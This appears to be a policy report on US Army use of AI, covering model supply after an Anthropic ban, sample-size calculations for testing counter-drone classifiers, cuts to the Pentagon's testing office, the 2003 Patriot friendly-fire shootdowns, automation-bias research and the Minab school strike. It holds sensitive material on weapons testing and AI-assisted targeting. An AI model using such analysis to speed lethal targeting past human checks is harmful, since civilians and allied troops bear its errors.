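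When Hegseth announced the ban, he wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The Pentagon ordered the tool's removal, while Anthropic offered to help with the change. An Army unit planning for the loss of a model therefore has to consider a political decision in Washington as well as a supplier's refusal.

Staff who have worked with one model inside Maven for a year have some idea of when it leaves out a doubtful report or sounds too certain. Its replacement may be better overall but still make mistakes they don't expect. After a switch, the integrator also has to adjust the instructions it sends the model, and the Army has to repeat its tests.

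The ban affects companies that never dealt with Anthropic directly. Contractors have been receiving requests to certify that they don't use its products, and the rule covers anything used "as part of the performance of" a contract. National Law Review says it is unclear whether this includes an accounting tool or other software built on Claude. Some contractors may remove all such software to be safe. For the nine companies writing applications for NGC2, that could mean changing the tools their programmers use as well as the product that soldiers see.

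The Army can prepare for the next such order by having a second model tested and ready for any task that a headquarters depends on. Maven and NGC2 should also record which model and version produced each summary or recommendation. Without that record, a commander who saw target nominations double in a week couldn't tell whether the increase came from enemy movement or a software change.

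## Testing before fielding

Testing should show users what an AI system gets wrong before they rely on it, including when an Army headquarters switches to a different model or an anti-drone gun gets a software update. Without that knowledge, a soldier who has the power to overrule a classifier can't tell when to do so. Owen Daniels of CSET argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that people can exercise judgment over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries, which they learn through development, testing and training.

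### Five checks, and what the company controls

A weapon that uses AI normally goes through five checks, not counting the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons. The checks overlap in practice, and the lawyers should start work well before the last test.

| Check | Who runs it | What it can establish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | The company | Whether the software meets its specification | Training data, test data and the choice of results to report, unless the contract limits this |
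| Army tests with soldiers | The programme office and a unit | Whether soldiers can use the system and what annoys or confuses them | The version on trial, and the engineers who fix it on the spot |
| Independent operational test | The Army's testers, with a Pentagon office overseeing some programmes | Whether an ordinary unit can do its job with the system in realistic conditions | The version on trial, and much of the data that would explain a failure |
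| Legal review | Army lawyers | Whether the law allows the weapon in its intended use | Some of the evidence the lawyers read |
| Monitoring after release | The unit and the programme office | Whether the system still performs as it did in testing | Updates, and sometimes the logs |

A company can honestly overrate its software in the first check. Suppose it photographs six enemy vehicles on one range, trains the software on most of the pictures and tests it on the rest. The software might score 99 per cent because it has learned to recognise those six vehicles, or even the colour of the soil. The Army can protect itself by keeping a set of test images that the company never sees.

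Soldiers with ordinary training should run the second check, the independent test, without engineers present. If an engineer helps by restarting the software between runs, the soldiers may not see a fault that they will later face without help.

### Why learned software is harder to test than a gun

Engineers understand why a gun barrel behaves as it does, so if it works at 20 degrees below zero and at 40 above, they can be fairly sure that it works at 10. It is harder to generalise from tests of a classifier that tells rocket launchers from logging trucks, because the software uses patterns learned from training pictures instead of rules written by people. Mud, snow or a tarpaulin can change the label even when a person would barely notice the difference, so success under two sets of conditions is weak evidence about a third.

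A test range also lacks much of what the software will encounter in a war. It has few civilian vehicles, no burning buildings, and only the targets the Army could borrow or build. In combat, the enemy will also be trying to fool the software.

Updates to AI models cause testers the most trouble. When a manufacturer changes a gun's trigger, testers can concentrate on the trigger. Retraining a model can change parameters throughout it, so teaching it to recognise a new attack drone might make it worse at recognising geese. The code may not have changed at all, so testers can't find such a problem by reading it and have to run the tests again.

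### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Army wants to be 95 per cent confident that an anti-drone gun's software mistakes something harmless, such as a bird or a friendly drone, for an attacker less than 1 per cent of the time.

If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the software would get each trial right with a probability of 0.99, and *n* trials in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The tester needs enough trials to bring that probability below 5 per cent:

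0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without an error. By the same calculation, showing that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials. A hundred trials are too few, because software with a 1 per cent error rate would get through them without an error more than a third of the time.

These figures assume that the system makes no errors. If the tester plans to allow one error, the number of tests required rises from 299 to 473, and if the tester allows two, it rises to 628. If the company fixes a fault, it must restart the count because the repaired software is a new version.

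Whether a 1 per cent false-target rate is good enough depends on where the weapon will be used. At that rate, it would mistake about five out of 490 civilian vehicles for targets.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second will take 300 pictures of one gull in ten seconds, but those pictures are much closer to one trial than to 300. A company that counts each picture as a trial can make a small test look large.

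Suppose the gun passes all 299 trials in the desert, in daylight, and the Army sends it to a wooded coast. The result still holds for the desert in daylight, but it is little evidence of how the gun would perform at dusk with gulls around. Testers would need 12 sets of 299 trials, or 3,588 in all, to cover three kinds of terrain by day and by night, with and without jamming. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 598 hours, or about 75 eight-hour days.

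Spreading the original 299 trials over the 12 conditions instead, with about 25 in each, gives a fair picture of average performance but can hide a high error rate in one condition. If the software misjudges 5 per cent of objects in one condition, it still has a 28 per cent chance of completing 25 trials there without an error.

Strictly speaking, the count of trials goes back to zero when the model changes. If a company released a new version every month, testers who need 75 working days would never finish testing one version before the next came out. The practical answer is to record the sensor data from every trial and replay it through each new version, which a computer could do overnight. Replays would catch many cases where an update broke something that used to work. But the Army has to own the recordings, and it must keep some of them from the company, because good results on recordings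 used to train the software don't show that it can handle new data. The Army also needs some fresh outdoor trials, since old recordings don't include new drones.

These calculations do not account for deliberate deception. They hold only if the objects in the trials are a fair sample of what the gun will encounter, but an enemy who finds one paint scheme that fools the software will use it on every drone. However many ordinary trials the Army runs, it also needs people whose job is to look for such tricks.

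### Cuts to the independent testing office

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to make sure that autonomous weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association. The director's office now has far fewer people for such work than it had two years ago.

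Congress created the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 after weapons failures including the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office oversees tests that the services mostly run themselves, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, writing that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and delayed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

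The office lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). POGO reports that it also dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list, and with them the operational testing of the Army's new rifle. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 Pentagon projects on a fast-track buying route called the middle tier of acquisition, according to a GAO review covered in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these projects.

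Hegseth's concern about duplication is reasonable. The Army has its own testers, who don't work for the programme offices, and a second set of officials in Washington can slow a project without learning anything new. But the Army's testers answer to Army leaders, who have promised to field several kinds of robot by 2028. An outside office has made no such promise, so it can report a bad result more freely. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon risked losing this independence.

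In a spending agreement, House and Senate negotiators expressed concern about the staff cuts and provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to ArcaMax. Their statement of concern was not legally binding and has not forced a change. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by another two-thirds, while the Senate committee wants to give it more work.

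Outsiders can also see less of its work. By August 2026 the office had taken its public reports off its website, and reading them there now requires a Pentagon access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times. That is a reasonable concern about new reports, but a weaker reason to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained to Hegseth that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports.

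There is no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops because of the cuts. This is little reassurance, because the cuts are recent and they shrank the office that might have found such a case.

### What the lawyers review

Before the Army uses any new weapon, its lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a lawful target. They judge the weapon in its normal, intended use. The commander must decide separately, at the time, whether a particular strike is lawful.

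The lawyers can settle the point about aiming for a rifle with a table of its accuracy, but for a weapon that picks out its own targets, they need to know how often the software is wrong where the Army means to use it. The legal review can therefore be no more reliable than the tests before it. If the company retrains the software, the lawyers' conclusion rests on evidence about a version no longer in use. The lawyers could deal with this by listing in the review which software changes would require a new review.

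### Ten days for a counter-drone weapon

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone equipment to troops faster. It gives lawyers a target of ten days to review each counter-drone weapon, ExecutiveGov reports, while equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, does not need extensive legal review. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk. If testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim approvals so that troops can use the system before the paperwork is complete. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's joint counter-drone task force.

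Hegseth reissued the memo on 5 November with changes to the legal review process. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that lawyers now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel. Officials must still record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

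The argument behind that phrase is serious. If one drone a week gets through a base's defences and a new gun would stop half of those, then during twelve more weeks of testing, six drones would get through that the gun would have stopped. One drone that hits a crowded tent can kill a dozen people. Those deaths don't appear in any test report, so an official who thinks only about faults in the gun will wait too long. Hegseth took the same view of military AI as a whole in a January speech, saying that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ.

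The argument is weaker if the gun might kill people on its own side. A gun that sometimes fires at helicopters in poor light could kill a crew in its first month. The Army could still send it to the base under an interim approval, on condition that a soldier approves every shot and that the gun stays off while friendly aircraft are landing. This would give the soldiers some protection and the testers results from the base. The Army could allow automatic fire later, once those results supported it.

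The ten-day target isn't necessarily reckless, because the ten days start only when the lawyers have received the required information. That may be plenty of time if the information includes independent results from similar terrain, but if they get only a brochure and the company's own accuracy figure, another three months of desk review wouldn't tell them much more.

Reusing another organisation's approval is harder to defend for learned software than for hardware. Hegseth wants officials to accept test results that another service or agency has already cleared, when commanders face the same threat. This makes sense for a battery or a gun mount, which behaves much the same in Texas and Poland. But a classifier that passed in Texas may never have been trained or tested on birds found in Poland, such as storks. The standard testing guidelines that the task force adopted in March should at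 least make it easier to compare results from different places. The Army could also treat any retraining, and any move to a place with different birds or air traffic, as a material change. It would then need to replay the recorded trials and add some local ones, but not repeat the whole review.

The memo also changes the incentives of the people who sign. Anyone who refuses must explain why in writing, but the principles ExecutiveGov lists don't require the same of someone who approves on weak evidence. Asking for a short signed statement of the evidence in both cases would take little time.

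Some testing saves time. In December 2025 GAO compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in short rounds and keep asking users for feedback. Pentagon policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but the policies that govern most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one about the Navy.

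### GAO's survey of ten projects

The Pentagon's standard for safe AI dates from 2020, when it adopted ethical principles for the technology. A memo of May 2021 turned them into six "foundational tenets" of responsible AI. These cover oversight, the trust of the troops, managing risk over a product's whole life, putting responsible AI into requirements, working with allies and others outside the Pentagon, and training a workforce. The tenet on trust is the most relevant to testing, because it calls for verification and real-time monitoring. The Pentagon meant the tenets to encourage the use of AI as well as restrain it, because it expected people to adopt AI sooner if they had reason to trust it.

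GAO examined ten AI projects, one from each of ten parts of the military, for its report of 14 October 2026. The Army's project was the XM30 fighting vehicle. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Any honest test of a new weapon should turn up some risks, so the four who had identified none may be the greater concern. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements were aligned with the tenets. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and three didn't know.

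The answers about requirements and monitoring matter most, because a company has little reason to build logs and alerts that nobody has asked for. Another obstacle, according to an Air Force respondent in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), was that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the software that handles targets probably runs.

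GAO warned against generalising from the ten projects. The Pentagon had counted 378 and thought the real number was higher. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and only one belonged to the Army. The survey therefore can't establish how common these gaps are, but it does show that an official could be a year or two into building a military AI system without knowing whether anyone would monitor it afterwards.

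The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which might have helped, had filled only three of its ten posts. A working council meant to share methods between the services didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the military told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during those months. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for putting the tenets into practice.

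GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. The division's parent office had also lost some standing in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it from under the deputy defence secretary to under the head of research and engineering.

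### Checking a contractor's model after it arrives

One rule has become stronger since GAO's survey. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires the services to work out the risks of each AI capability, verify before deployment that it meets its performance benchmarks, and keep monitoring those benchmarks while it is in use (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). An instruction has more force than the 2021 memo, so "don't know" should no longer be an acceptable answer about monitoring. But the Army still has to pick the benchmarks, and a target-recognition model could meet a benchmark for speed while its false-target rate went up.

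The instruction also requires developers to record the models, versions and important datasets used to generate or test software. These records would help investigators trace a fault that an AI coding tool had introduced. The requirement does not clearly cover the images used to train a target classifier, so the Army would be wise to ask for those in the contract.

Project Linchpin is the Army's main attempt to do such checking in one place. The Army set it up to give its programmes a shared, secure pipeline for training, testing, deploying and monitoring models from many companies, beginning with models for intelligence sensors. TITAN, the targeting ground station, was its intended first customer. The Army would hold the test data and run each company's model through the same trials, so a small programme office with no AI specialists could get a proper evaluation without building its own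 laboratory. But the Army has not published how many contractors' models Linchpin has tested or turned down, so it is hard to judge whether the project stops bad models or mainly provides computing tools to people who want them.

The Army's code scans and technical reviews of NGC2 applications, which it tightened after the 2025 security memo, check for ways an intruder might get in. They don't test accuracy, so a program could pass all of them and still label a logging truck as a rocket launcher.

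Testers also need a standard to test against. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that companies had sometimes introduced AI to federal agencies that had no specific requirement for it. If the Army accepts a new model this way, as part of a product it already uses, nobody may have decided how many errors are acceptable. Before the update goes out, an officer could write down the highest false-target rate the unit will accept, the places where the model must stay within that rate, and the name of the person who will switch it off if it doesn't.

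## Whether human review works in operations

A soldier's approval adds safety only if the soldier sometimes stops the system from making a mistake. Trials can measure how often software is wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often a tired crew will notice the errors in wartime. Much of the evidence on that comes from inquiries into deaths. The Army's best-documented case involves its Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

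### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which batteries used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, warned in a 1992 paper against relying on it, but couldn't persuade the people who ran the system.

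In 2003 Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

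The first was a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, according to The Register (2004). Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, not the aircraft itself, according to MIT Technology Review. As the Tornado descended, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

The crew had about a minute to decide and very little information to check. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the British inquiry's findings. A battery can send an aircraft a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft should reply with the right code. Coalition aircraft used two codes. The battery hadn't loaded one of them, and the Tornado didn't answer the other, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery's communications equipment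 was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a radio relay through a neighbouring battery but no data link to show them the wider air picture.

The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because of the missing reply, so when the crew looked for a reply and found none, they were only repeating the computer's check. The inquiry thought the computer could have changed its classification if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

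US Central Command blamed the Tornado's equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to Aviation Week. The British inquiry did not fault the crew either. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", so it is hard to say how much of the decision was the crew's. The soldiers killed two allies by doing what the Army had taught them, so the procedures deserve more criticism than the soldiers do.

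Commanders then tried to restore a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Later, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared to fire, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the missile's seeker found a Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Nathan White, died instantly.

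This second case shows the risk of adding safeguards in a hurry. The standby rule required a human decision before every launch, but the officer making that decision either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The attackers thought the battery belonged to the enemy.

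Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. A crew about to fire, however, needs to know how often an engagement hits a friendly aircraft. By Hawley's count, that happened in two of 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so this is the same problem as picking out a few tanks among hundreds of trucks, but on a much larger scale.

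### What the Army changed

The Air Force reacted first. It barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed Patriot from the fighting, and that luckily no more missiles came. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots in 2017.

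The Defense Science Board found that the identification signals had performed very poorly, as training exercises had already shown, and that air defence systems shared too little of what they detected. For a more lasting fix, it recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators, supported by new software, displays and training. Officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

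By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of decisions to fire. Its instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 in training and were teaching soldiers to question the computer's classification. But the training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. He had seen officials treat the requirement for human control as met when there was little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

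### Too much trust and too little

The Patriot crews' problem was automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement, and it can also kill people. A crew that insists on examining every track in a mass missile attack may be overwhelmed and let through missiles that the automatic mode would have stopped. Only teaching soldiers to be suspicious of software would therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

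*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

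The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was described as having been through extensive testing and training or as still undergoing them. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This probably understates how readily they deferred to the AI, because the random design suggests that the advice contradicted them only about half the time. If they changed their answers only when it did, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. The advice was about as accurate as a coin toss, though they had no way of knowing this. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points.

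How often people switched to the AI's answer varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course could make them more likely to defer to the software than no course would.

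That is only a possibility, because the researchers measured people's backgrounds and did not train anyone. People who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. The switching rate also counts changes from wrong answers to right ones, so it measures reliance, not error. Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this task. Their argument is weak for Patriot crews with months of practice but better for staff officers who have just started using Maven.

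### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Central Command, which directs forces from all the services in the Middle East, carried out the strike, so it was a joint operation rather than an Army one. It matters to the Army because Central Command prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, which Army headquarters also use.

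Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site of the Minab school strike as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that a year later it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The images appear in the fullest account of what went wrong, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

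That account relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Bloomberg had earlier reported that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The White House then demanded an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had to finalise targets quickly, and Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

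The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as the contract required but its users believed it was doing a check that nobody had asked Palantir to build.

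A human check was also missing, as nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the school. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

It is still unknown whether AI changed the result. The site went into Maven with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day, but Maven also contains much ordinary software, and the public accounts don't establish which functions handled this target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that they also don't show that an AI system chose the school by itself. The wrong label came from human records, and a staff working on paper could have copied it too. The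 more plausible criticism is that AI contributed indirectly, because it let people work faster than they could check and some of them thought it was checking for them.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its report on the Iran school strike. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. The House and Senate defence bills both contain provisions to force the report's release. The causes of the strike were still not public on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian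 news item that draws on reporting by The Atlantic.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. A White House spokeswoman said the UN body behind the mission had achieved nothing for human rights.

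AI's role in the war went beyond this one target. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets, and NDTV reported that the military used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations. None of this reporting shows how often reviewers rejected the software's proposals, which would be the most useful figure for judging human control.

### What makes a review real

The day before the UN mission reported, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in Washington. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that people making the final decision often lack the time, information or ability to challenge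 a recommendation. She also doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a mistake soon enough to prevent harm.

Her list is a good start, and the Patriot and Minab cases suggest adding training and a record of how often people overrule the machine.

| Condition | What the cases show | What the Army has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | The Tornado crew had about a minute | Goals for speed, but no general minimum time for a check |
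| Independent information | The crew's only check used a signal the computer had already used | Plans to connect more sensors through NGC2 |
| Permission to refuse | Patriot training encouraged crews to fire early | Operators in one corps switched off algorithms that were failing |
| Training | Patriot crews had practised drills more than judgement | An eight-hour Maven course, Patriot lessons on questioning the computer, and a new AI career field |
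| Records of overruling | A log of approvals cannot distinguish careful agreement from habit | No published rates |

The Army could give reviewers more time by limiting how many targets each person handles, but more time helps little if they see only the original label. At Minab, the information that could have saved the school already existed in satellite images and an analyst's notes. A targeting screen could show when someone last verified a building's use, so an officer who saw "last checked 2016" beside a target in a town would have an obvious reason to stop. The system could also block a target from moving forward if that date was too old.

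Analysts who are allowed to reject targets must keep that permission even after they wrongly reject one. If an analyst rejects a suspected rocket launcher and it later kills American soldiers, everyone will know about the mistake, but the blame for approving a building that turns out to be a school may be spread across a dozen people and a database. Approval is therefore safer for the analyst's career. A commander can change this by accepting honest rejections that later prove wrong, and by not judging staff mainly on speed.

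In December 2025 the Army created a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. But a few specialists at headquarters can't make up for a lack of skill in the person approving the target, who may be a sergeant with a day's instruction. Hawley also proposes keeping operators in their jobs for longer and giving them difficult, ambiguous cases to practise on. This would be harder for the Army than creating a career field, because it would have to change how it moves people between posts.

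Records require the fewest resources of the five, but counting rejections isn't enough to show whether review works. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and the staff reject 40, or 4 per cent. If 30 of those were wrong and 10 were real targets, review prevented 30 bad strikes, missed 20 and let 10 real targets go. If all 40 were real targets, review made things worse, because it prevented no bad strikes and let 40 real targets go.

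The Army can test human review in an exercise by planting errors among the target nominations, for instance by labelling a school as a barracks and leaving a recent photograph where a careful analyst would find it. It can then count how many errors the staff catch, which is hard to do during a war because nobody knows straight away which nominations were wrong. If the staff caught 16 of 20 planted errors at 50 targets an hour but only 5 of 20 at 200, the Army would know roughly how fast it could go before approval became a formality.

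### Whether AI could reduce civilian harm

People also make terrible mistakes when AI plays little part. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because of a misidentification, and people let the Minab record go out of date. Automation has also saved lives. Although Hawley criticises it, he accepts that humans can't manage the details of intercepting a ballistic missile in the time available. The nine Iraqi missiles of 2003 might have killed many soldiers if they had not been intercepted.

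There is less evidence for targets on the ground. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but we can't tell how well it works without knowing how many it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg suggested automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any conflict. Such a check might well have caught a school that had operated openly for years.

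The best use of AI in targeting is probably to raise objections to proposed targets, because a mistaken objection usually takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, whereas a mistaken nomination can get civilians killed. The Army could test the benefit by giving two teams the same target list with planted errors and letting only one team use software that raises objections.

A second opinion can also come from people who know a town, because they can notice things that appear in no database. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, launched in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. This is their judgement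 rather than a measurement.

An automatic check could also lead staff to miss stale intelligence, the problem it was meant to solve. Even before Palantir had built a function to catch stale intelligence, some of Central Command's staff trusted Maven to do so. Now that the function exists, they have more reason to treat a target as cleared when the software raises no warning. The screen should therefore list which checks the software ran on a target, which sources it used and how old they were, so that an analyst can see what nobody has checked.

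## Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose an Army division at war is using command software to search for rocket launchers. One company, the integrator, assembled the system, and another trained its recognition model. At dusk the model labels a civilian truck full of irrigation pipes as a launcher. A sergeant looks at the picture for 15 seconds and confirms the label. A lieutenant colonel approves the strike, which kills the driver and five farm workers and wounds an American soldier at a nearby checkpoint.

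Long before the war, the model maker's tests had shown that the model confused long loads with launchers when the sun was low. The model maker told the integrator, which didn't pass the warning on to the Army.

The case is invented. The table shows what each party might have to answer for under American law as it stands.

| Party | What it could be held to | By whom | What would probably get in the way |
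|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant (operator) | Orders, training and reasonable care | Superiors or a court martial | The wrong label and the 15 seconds |
| Lieutenant colonel (commander) | The law of war and the rules of engagement | Superiors or a court martial | An honest and reasonable mistake |
| Army buyer | Rules on testing and purchasing | Superiors, inspectors general, Congress | Victims can rarely sue officials for doing their jobs |
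| Integrator | The contract, reasonable care, honesty towards the Army | The Army, the Justice Department, victims | Contractor defences, secrecy, the colonel's approval |
| Model maker | Its licence terms and reasonable care | The integrator, victims | A licence that promises little |
| United States | International law and its own claims laws | Other governments, Congress | Immunity from most lawsuits over combat |

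### Why an honest mistake is usually not a crime

The colonel meant to kill the people in the truck but believed they were a launcher crew, and killing an enemy crew in war is lawful. Military law treats this as a mistake of fact. An honest belief is generally enough to defeat a murder charge that depends on intent. For charges that depend on carelessness, the belief must also be reasonable. These include involuntary manslaughter, which requires serious carelessness, and negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, for which ordinary carelessness can be enough.

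A court martial would judge the colonel on the information available at the time, including anything a careful officer would have looked for. Approving the strike might have been negligent if a second image on the same screen clearly showed pipes, or if the division had warned its officers about long loads at dusk. But nobody had warned this colonel, and a trained sergeant had confirmed the label. The software's error makes a conviction less likely because it makes the colonel's belief more reasonable.

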